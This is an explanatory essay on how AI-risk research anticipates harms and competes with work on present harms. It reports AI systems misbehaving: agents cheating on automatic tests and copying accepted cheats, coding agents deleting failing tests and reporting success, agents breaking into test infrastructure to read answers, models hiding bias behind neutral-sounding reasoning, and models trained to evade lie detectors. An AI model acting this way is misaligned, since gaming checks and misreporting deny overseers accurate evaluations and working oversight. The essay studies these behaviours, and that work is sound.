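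A model that cheats on a hacking test by breaking into the test's infrastructure to read the answer has still shown some hacking ability. One that finds the answer on a website has shown much less, and a government that relied on its score would overestimate the danger.

### Reproducing a feared behaviour

Researchers can also try to produce a feared behaviour on a small scale. They build a setting where it could occur, change one thing at a time and see what makes it more or less common. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used this method to test whether AI agents working together would pick up bad habits from each other. He ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models, and registered his plans beforehand so that he couldn't choose his analysis to suit the results.

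The bad habit was cheating on a task to pass an automatic check. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Rejecting the cheat did little to stop this, because most agents copied it even when it was labeled "rejected".

The cheating also carried over to new work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

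These percentages probably won't hold in an office where agents do varied work and people read some of it. Vaid designed the tasks so that cheating was possible and easy to detect, and real tasks are messier. The comparisons are more useful than the percentages, since they show that a company can't assume rejecting a cheat is enough. It might also need to remove the cheat from the record that other agents read. An experimenter can learn this before large teams of agents are running anything important.

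An experiment of this kind can still mislead if the researcher has built the behaviour in. Researchers who train a model to deceive can learn what deception might look like and whether a given method detects it, but not how likely it is to arise by itself.

### The NeurIPS impact statements

In 2020 the NeurIPS conference required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, anticipating possible good and bad consequences for society. Reviewers could also flag papers for ethics specialists to examine. A year later the organisers replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist on which authors report whether they discussed any potential negative effects.

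*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average length was 169 words, and 10% of the papers effectively opted out, for example by declaring the question "not applicable". The organisers had allowed this for very theoretical work, and a quarter of the theory papers did so, compared with 2% of the papers on applications. Authors used "positive" and its synonyms an average of 4.6 times per statement, compared with 3.6 for "negative" and its synonyms. Word counts are a crude measure of candour, but authors had little reason to dwell on the damage their own paper might do while reviewers were deciding whether to accept it.

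Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, closely read 300 such statements. The most common subject they tallied was efficiency (30%), usually as a technical advantage with no link to anything outside the laboratory. Bias came up in 24% of statements and privacy in 19.3%, followed by the environment (10%), jobs (6.3%) and the media, mainly misinformation (6%). So most statements listed harms that were already well known in 2020. Only 10.3% mentioned when an effect might occur, and those rarely did more than distinguish immediate effects from later ones.

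The statements also came too late to change much. Nanayakkara and colleagues concluded from the wording that most authors wrote them near the end of a project, partly because the conference announced the rule after much of the work had begun. They cite a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted to the conference. The majority spent less than two hours on the statement, and respondents described it as a burden.

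The exercise had some value. Hundreds of authors discussed their work's effects on society, which machine-learning papers had almost never done before. Ashurst and colleagues found that some investigated the ethical problems thoroughly. But nobody could tell from the 2020 statements whether writing them changed what anyone studied next.

A later study offers some evidence, though from another conference, ICLR, which publishes rejected papers along with their reviews. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte et al., 2026) found 2,498 submissions that a reviewer had flagged for ethics concerns, and traced 446 of the rejected or withdrawn ones to a later version. Of these later versions, 217 showed no visible change in response to the concern, and 153 mainly changed their discussion of it. Only 76 (17%) showed a change to the research or its procedures, such as removing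 people's names from data or adding a safety evaluation.

Nishi and colleagues couldn't count authors who abandoned a project because of a flag, so the true effect may be larger. But some of the 76 may have made the change for unrelated reasons. In most of the 25 review histories they read in full, only one of three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern. Authors often made concessions while the reviewers could still change their scores, then dropped those concessions after rejection. One author they interviewed called peer review "really about an editorial process".

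Both episodes suggest that asking for foresight at the end of a project mostly improves the wording of the paper. Nishi and colleagues recommend an ethics review before researchers collect data and run experiments, while the project is still easy to change. Collingridge's argument would probably support this timing, although reviewers would also know less then about what the project might lead to.

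### Reward hacking, from a cleaning robot to working agents

The best way to test anticipatory research is to look at old warnings. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, described reward hacking in 2016. In one example, a designer rewards a cleaning robot for not seeing any mess, and the robot switches off its own vision. The paper also cited a real case, an earlier experiment in which an evolutionary program was supposed to produce a circuit that kept time, but instead produced a radio that picked up a regular signal from a nearby computer.

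They also suggested ways to prevent it. A designer could combine different rewards, so that a trick that satisfies one fails on another, or plant "trip wires", which are weaknesses left open on purpose so that someone gets an alert when a system exploits them.

Ten years later, reward hacking is a measurable fault in commercial products. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. At the high end, the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) lists SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%.

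The prediction was clearly right, but it is harder to establish whether it improved prevention. The large differences between models, including models from the same company, suggest that developers can reduce reward hacking a great deal, but Gray Swan measures behaviour and doesn't trace it to a training method. Companies would also have worked on the problem even without the prediction, since customers don't want a coding agent that deletes a failing test and reports success.

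The early research named the fault and gave people a reason to look for it. Amodei and his co-author Paul Christiano soon helped to develop training from human feedback, partly to teach goals that are hard to write down. That method became a standard part of building chatbots, but it also created a new kind of reward to hack, because a model can learn to give answers that raters like even when those answers are wrong.

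Even a decade of notice didn't prevent a serious case. InternetUA describes the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face as reward hacking, because OpenAI's agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Everyone involved was familiar with the general problem, but that evidently didn't help them predict which part of their test environment would fail.

### Offensive cyber ability

In 2018 Miles Brundage and colleagues forecast in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* that AI would make cyberattacks cheaper and let attackers automate work that needed skilled people. This was mainly an argument about the future until 2026, when it became something researchers could measure.

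AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra, its predecessor, finished 11 runs and needed 42.6 hours and $429. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen before in its simulated networks.

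AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so members of the public might not be able to do the same with them. The network also had no active defenders, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is still striking, as is the change since April, when the best model could finish a much easier test only three times in ten.

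The specialists correctly predicted the direction of progress but misjudged its speed. Tests for dangerous abilities can go out of date almost as quickly as forecasts. AISI spent five months building a test range, and OpenAI's models solved it the first time AISI tested them. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

Early work seems to have helped more with cyber risks than with reward hacking. OpenAI had already defined "Critical" cyber ability, including carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. When OpenAI couldn't rule out that level based on early results for its upcoming Astra model, it expanded its testing of the model's safeguards and security controls. The threshold gave the company a reason to act before release and gave others a public standard to hold it to. AISI later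 said its own results supported the "Critical" rating.

Government preparation also mattered, because AISI had the staff, the test network and a working relationship with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre before the models arrived. The centre had reviewed the design of Zero Energy, and responded to the results by telling organisations to reassess their defences immediately. A separate British project, described in *When AI Leaves the Lab*, is exploring how government security teams can use the same kind of model for defence. If AISI had waited for a wave of attacks before starting to build the network, the first results from it would have taken about five months.

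None of this shows how many attacks the preparation has prevented. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" and still released it, so the threshold affected how the company released the model but didn't prevent the release. A company's safeguards also can't stop an attacker who uses someone else's model.

### A warning that came too early

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs, and withheld the full version because people might use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in stages, and in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse, it published the full model. Many researchers had thought from the start that the warning was exaggerated.

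Critics were right that GPT-2 was too unreliable to be much use to a propagandist. But the warning about its misuse was borne out later, when newer models made convincing fraud and misinformation cheap to produce. The episode also encouraged the useful practice of releasing powerful models gradually and watching how people used them. The technical preparation soon became outdated. OpenAI published a detector for GPT-2's writing, but writing by later models was much harder to recognise, and in 2023 the company withdrew a newer detector because it wasn't accurate enough. This supports the sceptics' objection, since researchers had built a defence for a system that soon stopped mattering.

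Being early also has drawbacks. If experts raise an alarm several times before the danger arrives, people may ignore them when it does. A wrong forecast can also do damage if people follow it. In 2016 the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. Five years later, many hospitals were short of radiologists, and following his advice would have made the shortage worse.

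### A harm that most early work missed

Researchers who tried to anticipate AI harms paid little attention to the risk that people would become emotionally dependent on chatbots, or that chatbots would encourage their delusions. Those harms are now central to the American states' lawsuits against OpenAI. Neither appears among the main themes that Nanayakkara and colleagues drew from the NeurIPS statements, which is unsurprising because most of the papers had nothing to do with chatbots. The omission is more significant in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the direct ancestor of the first ChatGPT. Its statement was the longest of all, at 4,337 words, and covered deliberate misuse, bias and energy use at length, but not how months of conversation might affect a lonely or unwell person.

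A few people foresaw the problem. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the simple chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, was alarmed by how quickly people confided in it, and wrote in 1976 that even short exposure could produce delusional thinking in ordinary people. In 2021 Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind included people's tendency to treat chatbots as human in a long list of risks from language models. But its inclusion led to little research, as the absence of company papers on chatbot addiction shows.

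One likely reason is that the usual methods are poorly suited to detecting emotional dependence. A test for dangerous abilities examines what a model can do in a few hours, and a threat model usually starts with an attacker. Emotional dependence requires neither an attacker nor an unusual ability. It develops over weeks as a particular person uses a particular product, and the company may earn more as the dependence gets worse.

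Evidence of harm from emotional dependence on chatbots was available on a small scale well before ChatGPT. Replika, a companion chatbot, had been on sale since 2017, and its users were describing their attachment and distress on public forums. Linnea Laestadius and colleagues studied those posts and published their findings in 2022. They did not need a forecast because this was already a present harm to the users of one niche product.

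## Do the two kinds of work compete or help each other?

Some critics of research on existential risk think it takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. This complaint became common in 2023, after the pause letter and the statement on extinction. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how people debate risk in public, uses as its example a *Nature* editorial from that June, which told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday".

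### The distraction argument

The argument starts from scarcity. A foundation can spend a dollar only once, a doctoral student writes one thesis, and a parliament passes a limited number of laws. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, has warned that talk of hypothetical catastrophe shifts both money and lawmakers' attention. Blake Richards and three colleagues, writing in the magazine *Noema*, suggested how this could happen. People copy one another's sense of what deserves attention, so one dramatic topic can crowd out the rest. (Their own fear was that AI would crowd out climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.)

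Many critics consider the loss unfair as well as wasteful. Roytburg and Miller call the result "deferred justice", in which people who face discrimination have to wait until someone has dealt with a speculative danger. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* applies the complaint to poorer countries, where misinformation like that already seen in Kenya could do much more damage than in rich ones.

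Ethics researchers also tend to see AI safety as better organised. Bristow and colleagues report a belief that it is better at recruiting students and at getting sympathetic people into influential posts. Some people in AI safety deny that there is an imbalance. AI safety does receive more philanthropic money, at least for money labelled as AI funding, but this doesn't show that the money would otherwise have gone to ethics research.

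The distraction argument makes at least three separate claims:

- **Public concern:** people who hear about extinction worry less about present harms.
- **Policy:** governments that take up existential risk do less about present harms.
- **Research resources:** some of the money and time that goes to future risks would otherwise have gone to present harms.

Any of these could be true without the others. For example, newspaper readers might worry about both present harms and future risks while a foundation moved its whole budget to one of them.

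### Public concern

The best evidence on public concern comes from three survey experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 10,800 people online: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

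Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various problems, how likely the problems were within ten years, or how much they would matter if they happened. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the average rating.

| What people rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
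| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Three of these changes were still statistically significant after a correction for many tests: both increases in the top row and the February increase for immediate harms. So people who read about extinction took it more seriously, and in one experiment they also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm.

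The fall of 0.42 is the only result that supports the critics. In May, people who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter less, perhaps because almost anything seems minor compared with the end of humanity. The result narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051) and didn't recur in the larger June experiment. It was probably due to chance, though a small effect is still possible.

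People in every group in the June experiment rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. This makes it less likely that dramatic stories dominate the public's view of AI.

The experiments have two important limits. Participants read a few headlines once, but the critics are worried about years of coverage. Participants could also rate both kinds of risk nine out of ten, whereas an editor with one front page, or a voter who writes to a politician about one issue, has to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi also asked for rankings in some experiments, but they tested the distraction claim with the ratings.

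Behaviour outside surveys gives weaker evidence in the same direction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of Google searches which found that interest in AI ethics grew or held steady after the spring of 2023. When searches for existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 and searches for copyright fell by 0.3. For most other topics the estimate was close to zero. Several prominent critics of the extinction warnings, including Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker, also gained Twitter followers faster during that period. All of this could have happened because ChatGPT made people curious about AI, which the statistical model could only partly account for.

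Some people who made the distraction argument have changed their minds. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, said in 2025 that he had been wrong.

### Policy

Governments kept working on present harms after the extinction statement. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the most capable models, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Between June and November that year, members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes, privacy, workers' rights and interference in elections. The order is stronger evidence than the bills, which are easy to introduce.

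The AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023 fits the critics' account better. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the other covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers argued that national governments and existing international bodies were better placed to handle present harms. That division of labour is reasonable if those bodies do the work, but the summit is no evidence that they did. British politicians had heard the critics' objection, since the House of Lords warned around the same time that exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers.

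Swoboda and colleagues examined a more detailed version of the argument. On this version, discussion of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation.
- It lets companies steer public discussion towards the future.
- It leads politicians to write laws about AI that doesn't exist yet.

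These effects, the argument continues, distract from present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues found little support for any of this. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the growth in generative AI investment, which rose almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion in 2023. Executives have dominated policy debates in many industries, and tobacco and energy companies did so by playing down risks. Companies also have to respond to present harms that damage their brands, as Google did when it withdrew an image generator that produced historically inaccurate pictures. Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, is hardly neutral because he works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, but readers can check most of these examples.

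Swoboda and colleagues also concede to critics that trade-offs between the two kinds of work could cause some distraction from present harms, though not necessarily much. Someone worried about present harms might want developers to remove biased and toxic material from training data, while someone worried about existential risk might consider that a poor use of effort. Rules that apply only to future, more capable systems could also leave current products alone.

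Narayanan thinks the two coalitions have often benefited from each other since the executive order, even though they generally don't want to work together. Both lost when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended its provisions on discrimination as well as those on dangerous models. More recently, nine American states have sued OpenAI over harm to its users, despite all the talk of extinction.

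None of this shows what governments would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. They might have passed stronger laws on present harms or paid much less attention to AI.

### Money and researchers' time

Evidence on whether the two kinds of work compete for research resources is the hardest to find. Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions, and the searches and policies that Swoboda and colleagues cite don't show where grant money or researchers' time would otherwise have gone.

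A few grants are evidence against a sudden collapse in funding for AI ethics. In August 2023, at the height of the argument, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, roughly four times as much per year as its 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. Ford also gave $1.1 million over two years to the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, after giving it $1 million over three years in 2021. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's effects on society, and Humanity AI has since promised $500 million. But foundations often plan grants many months ahead, and funding for AI ethics might have grown faster without the competition.

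To settle the question, someone would have to estimate displacement. If donors put an extra $10 million into research on future risks, and would otherwise have given $1 million of it to work on present harms, the displacement is 10%, and the critics' complaint applies to that $1 million. A researcher could ask donors about their second choices, follow scientists who change fields, or compare universities that received a large safety grant with similar ones that narrowly missed out. None of the main studies in this debate estimates displacement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left funding out of their comparison of the two fields and listed its influence among the open questions.

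Much of the philanthropic money for AI safety probably takes little away from work on present harms. Donors who came to AI through effective altruism were usually choosing between AI safety and causes such as malaria, animal welfare or pandemics. If they lost interest in existential risk from AI, most would probably return to those causes rather than pay for audits of hiring software. In that case, the people who lose out when these donors fund AI safety are mostly outside the AI debate.

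One kind of work is more likely to displace the other inside companies. A laboratory has a fixed number of researchers and computers in any given month, and a manager who assigns a team to one problem takes it off another. Company research has shifted towards aligning and testing models and away from studying bias and deployed products, which is consistent with displacement. The shift could also reflect commercial pressure, since alignment training makes products more useful. For talent, the likelihood of displacement is somewhere in between. A student who chooses a thesis on AI control can't spend those years studying welfare algorithms, but might otherwise have worked on making models more powerful.

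### The complaint in reverse

People who worry about existential risk sometimes complain, in turn, that attention to present harms distracts from it. Bristow and colleagues report their fear that work on algorithmic harms alone would be like "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic". Eliezer Yudkowsky has complained that smaller, current issues derailed the effort to stop AI from killing everyone.

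Some safety advocates add that work on future risks helps with present harms more than the reverse. They argue that if governments stopped companies from building AI that nobody can control, they would also gain time to deal with discrimination and unemployment, whereas a fair hiring tool does nothing to prevent a loss of control. The claim about gaining time is weak, because an employer can use a fully controllable system to discriminate, and a pause on new models would leave the existing ones in use.

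California may be an example of the reverse effect. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues cite this as evidence that politicians still deal with present problems. But one of Newsom's reasons for the veto was that the bill overlooked smaller, specialised models that might be just as disruptive, so concern about other risks helped to justify blocking a law on catastrophic ones. He also mentioned the burden on California's AI companies, which may have mattered more.

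There is even less research on this complaint than on the original one. Hoes and Gilardi set out to test only whether stories of existential risk draw concern away from immediate harms.

### What the two fields share

Competition for money would matter less if results from one kind of work helped with the other. This seems most likely for problems that AI ethics and AI safety share, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that researchers in the two fields usually want different things from a solution.

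Interpretability is one of the main problems the two fields share. Ethics researchers want explanations that people affected by a decision can understand and act on, while safety researchers want to monitor and control what a model does. Both fields also try to teach AI systems human values. Ethics researchers ask whose values to use and how to collect them fairly, and safety researchers develop methods for learning them from examples or feedback.

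Ethics and safety researchers both criticize benchmarks that measure the wrong thing or leak into training data. On governance, both groups want better coordination between countries, but ethics papers focus on who is accountable when something goes wrong, while safety papers focus on keeping systems reliable throughout their use.

Few papers bring the two sets of concerns together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 59 papers as "critical bridging", meaning they engage seriously with the other field and combine its ideas with their own. Another 72 combined ideas from both fields without really discussing the disagreements. Almost none of the others engaged with the other field. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to attack the other side's outlook, but only 1.5% of ethics papers did so.

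The bridging papers mostly deal with values. About 31% of them address moral reasoning, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. None addresses robustness against attacks, which is the subject of 20% of disengaged papers. This may be because it's hard to teach a chatbot good values without asking whose values to teach, while a researcher can make an image classifier harder to fool without taking a view on ethics.

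In the classification, the researchers' scores at first agreed only moderately with the language model's. Agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their scores, so the final figure isn't an independent check. The study also measures whether researchers in one field discuss the other, not whether their methods are useful to it. For example, an engineer can use a technique from a paper whose author has never thought about fairness.

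Techniques spread more easily when people work together, but most collaborations stay inside one community. Roytburg and Miller found that a chain of co-authors with five steps or fewer connects 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when they randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels.

Roytburg and Miller conclude that the connection between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58% of the shortest chains between the two fields, but the figure was still 53% with shuffled labels. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of chains that ran through the top 1% fell to zero, but the same thing happened in both randomised networks they used for comparison. Most scientific networks probably depend on a few prolific people, and the safety-ethics network seems only slightly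 more dependent on them. Losing those 100 authors would raise the share of collaborations inside one community only from 83.1% to 85.8%.

### A method that serves both aims

Research on hiring bias shows how a technique can help with both present harms and future risks. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models to decide which job applicants to interview. They gave each model résumés that differed only in signs of race or gender and told it not to discriminate.

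The instruction worked in a simple test. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, in favour of Black and female candidates. Removing names didn't fully solve the problem either, because models could infer race from details such as membership of a college's alumni network.

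They then edited the models from the inside. As a language model reads, it turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations, and these often represent a concept in a consistent way. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on short artificial texts about people of different races or genders, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other and rescale the result. This gives a "direction", a pattern in the numbers that tracks race or gender.
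3. Measure where each group's average lies along that direction, and find the midpoint.
4. Whenever the model reads a new résumé, move its activations to the midpoint along that direction and leave everything else as it was.

If *v* is the list of activations, *u* the direction (scaled to length one) and *b* the midpoint, the edited version is *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*, where *v*·*u* is the résumé's position along the direction. If the average position is 3 for one group and 1 for the other, the midpoint is 2. A résumé at 2.8 moves down by 0.8 and one at 1.1 moves up by 0.9. Both end up at 2, so the model can no longer use that direction to tell them apart.

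The edit usually reduced the bias to below 1%, and always to below 2.5%. It worked on real résumés even though the directions came from artificial texts. The models lost little general ability. Scores on a standard test fell by less than 0.5% for two of them and by between 1% and 3.7% for the Gemma-3 models. The method requires access to a model's internals, so an employer that rents a closed model would have to rely on the developer to use it.

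Safety researchers look for deception with methods closely related to those used to study bias. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) lists both bias reduction and lie detection among the uses of interpretability. Lie detection here means looking for a pattern in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes AI agents that could choose among many such tools to investigate a model for deception or a concealed gender bias.

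The hiring experiment also raised a concern about future risks. When the models explained their decisions in writing, they gave neutral-sounding reasons for biased choices, with no sign of the bias. Some safety researchers hope to catch a dangerous plan by reading a model's written reasoning. If ordinary discrimination can go unnoticed in that reasoning, a dangerous plan may well go unnoticed too.

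A method's success against bias is only weak evidence that it would work against a scheming model, which, unlike a merely biased one, might try to defeat the edit. Lie detectors already struggle when the deception is sophisticated or when someone has trained the model to evade them. A detector may also have learned the wrong pattern, such as whether a sentence contains the word "not". Some of the newer tools also haven't yet clearly helped the AI agents that investigate other models.

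### A method that serves one

Research on recourse, which means a way for someone to change an automated decision about them, has a much narrower use. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found concern about a lack of recourse only in ethics papers.

Suppose a lender gives every applicant 30 points, adds one for each £1,000 of income, and subtracts five for each recent late payment and one for each £500 of card debt. It approves anyone with at least 60. An applicant who earns £42,000, has one late payment and owes £5,000 gets 30 + 42 − 5 − 10 = 57 points. A recourse method searches for the easiest change that would add three points. The applicant can't undo the late payment and may not be able to earn £3,000 more, but could perhaps pay off £1,500 of debt.

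This could make a great difference to a rejected loan applicant, but it would do almost nothing to prevent a loss of control of AI, because it assumes a fixed rule, a cooperative lender and a person who has time to try again. Some work on future risks is just as specialised. For example, a proof about whether an AI system that rewrites its own code would keep its original goals would not help the applicant.

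Sometimes a safeguard for one problem makes another worse. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research in which methods for reducing toxic speech biased a model's predictions against marginalised groups. They also cite a proof that training a system to be both private and resistant to attack is harder than training it to be either one alone.

Publishing model weights creates a similar conflict. Open weights let universities and small companies use a model without depending on its developer, which reduces the concentration of power. But they also give criminals a copy that nobody can withdraw. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend systematic studies of how the two fields' safeguards interact and who suffers when they conflict.

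### Harms that add up

Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that present harms could themselves lead to an existential catastrophe. If so, the line between the two kinds of work would be less clear. Most writing on existential risk from AI describes what she calls decisive risk, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden disaster. She contrasts this with accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until some event triggers an irreversible collapse.

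She compares it to climate change, in which minor emissions add up to a large total. The danger comes partly from how harms interact. For example, misinformation makes people distrust official announcements, which does limited damage on an ordinary day but could be disastrous during an attack on the power supply.

In her illustration, set in 2040, AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have made it hard to know what is true, and governments watch their citizens constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that no longer trust one another fail to coordinate, until regional conflicts grow into larger wars. No single AI system in the story is powerful enough to destroy civilisation.

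*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI replaces them in each. It quotes a 2002 paper in which Nick Bostrom, better known for writing about sudden disasters, had already written that a slow erosion of human values could be an existential risk too.

One objection is that societies have collapsed before without humanity dying out or failing to recover. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This example supports her claim that shocks spread, but it doesn't show that the damage would be permanent, since economies recovered from the pandemic.

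Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out resistance. People strike, sue, vote, boycott products and change their minds, and any of these could slow or reverse a dangerous trend. He says Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both include only feedback that makes matters worse. This is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries and says researchers need to find out when corrective forces would stop working. But he is right about her examples. When citizens in her account resist surveillance, the government responds with more of it. Jedlička adds that resistance could cause serious conflict, so it wouldn't necessarily make the future safer.

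Nobody has a good estimate of how likely an accumulative catastrophe is. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think it less plausible than the decisive kind, but that is not evidence that it is likely. She suggests using computer simulations to study how harms spread between economic, political and military systems. These could show which connections matter most, though their results would depend heavily on assumptions about how people react.

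If she is right, some research on present harms is also research on existential risk, and someone who cares only about human survival has a reason to fund it. She thinks how social harms build up deserves as much attention as the failures of superintelligent systems. Alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI, she proposes separate bodies that monitor different parts of society and share warnings, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system.

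*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) makes a related case for studying harms that develop through daily use, even when they don't threaten human survival. Such harms are easy to overlook because no single conversation or decision breaks a rule. Emotional dependence on chatbots developed this way, and researchers were slow to study it.

Even under the accumulative hypothesis, only some studies of present harms would count as work on existential risk. Kasirzadeh says that not all social harms could become existential, and most current studies examine one system or one kind of harm at a time. An audit could show that a hiring tool is biased without showing whether unemployment, distrust and cyberattacks make one another worse. To learn that, researchers might study whether people fooled by deepfakes ignore genuine emergency warnings, or whether towns that lose many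 jobs to automation recover more slowly from a cyberattack.

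## How would one work out the best division?

The basic rule is to move effort from one kind of work to the other until the last unit does equal good on both sides. If the last million dollars spent on present harms does less good than another million would do on future risks, moving it raises the total good done, and the same holds in the other direction.

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce worked out this rule for science in 1879. In *Economy of Research*, he asked how much of a scientist's limited energy, time and money each investigation should get. According to Mapping Ignorance's *The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (2)* (2013), he proposed dividing these resources so that every problem has the same "economic urgency", which economists would now call marginal utility. Peirce added that this assumes people do research to find the truth, and that the economics are "entirely different"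 when they want personal distinction.

### A worked example

Applying the rule requires an assumption about how quickly returns diminish. A common choice is logarithmic returns, where each doubling of effort adds the same benefit, so going from 10 researchers to 20 helps as much as going from 100 to 200. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, defends this assumption for problems whose difficulty is very uncertain. If a solution is equally likely to take about ten, a hundred or a thousand years of work, each tenfold increase in effort adds roughly the same chance of success. The value of one more unit of work is then inversely proportional to the amount of work the problem already gets.

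Let *x* be the share of effort that goes to future risks, so that 1 − *x* goes to present harms. Let *a* and *b* be weights for how much good a given percentage increase in effort does on each side. The total benefit is

*a*·ln(*x*) + *b*·ln(1 − *x*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. One more unit of effort adds *a*/*x* on future risks and *b*/(1 − *x*) on present harms. These are equal when *x* = *a*/(*a* + *b*), which is the best share for future risks.

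Suppose the weights are equal and 90% of effort now goes to present harms. (The real shares depend heavily on whether one counts papers or grants.) One more unit of effort then adds 1/0.1 = 10 units of good if spent on future risks, nine times as much as the 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1 it adds if spent on present harms. With equal weights, the best division is half and half.

If work on future risks is only a third as effective, *a* is a third of *b* and the best share for future risks falls to 25%. A funder who starts from the 90–10 split should still favour future risks at first, because another dollar there does three times as much good as one spent on present harms. If $90 million goes to present harms and $10 million to future risks, the next $20 million should all go to future risks, bringing their share to $30 million of $120 million. After that, 25% of new money should go to future risks and 75%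 to present harms.

The table shows the best share for other weights. The last column gives the cost of keeping future risks at 10%. This is the fraction of the budget that a funder could lose and still do as much good as with the 10% split, by dividing the rest in the best way.

| Weight of future risks compared with present harms | Best share for future risks | Cost of staying at 10% |
|---|---|---|
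| One hundredth | 1% | 7% of the budget |
| One ninth | 10% | None |
| One third | 25% | 9% |
| Equal | 50% | 40% |
| Three times | 75% | 70% |
| Nine times | 90% | 83% |

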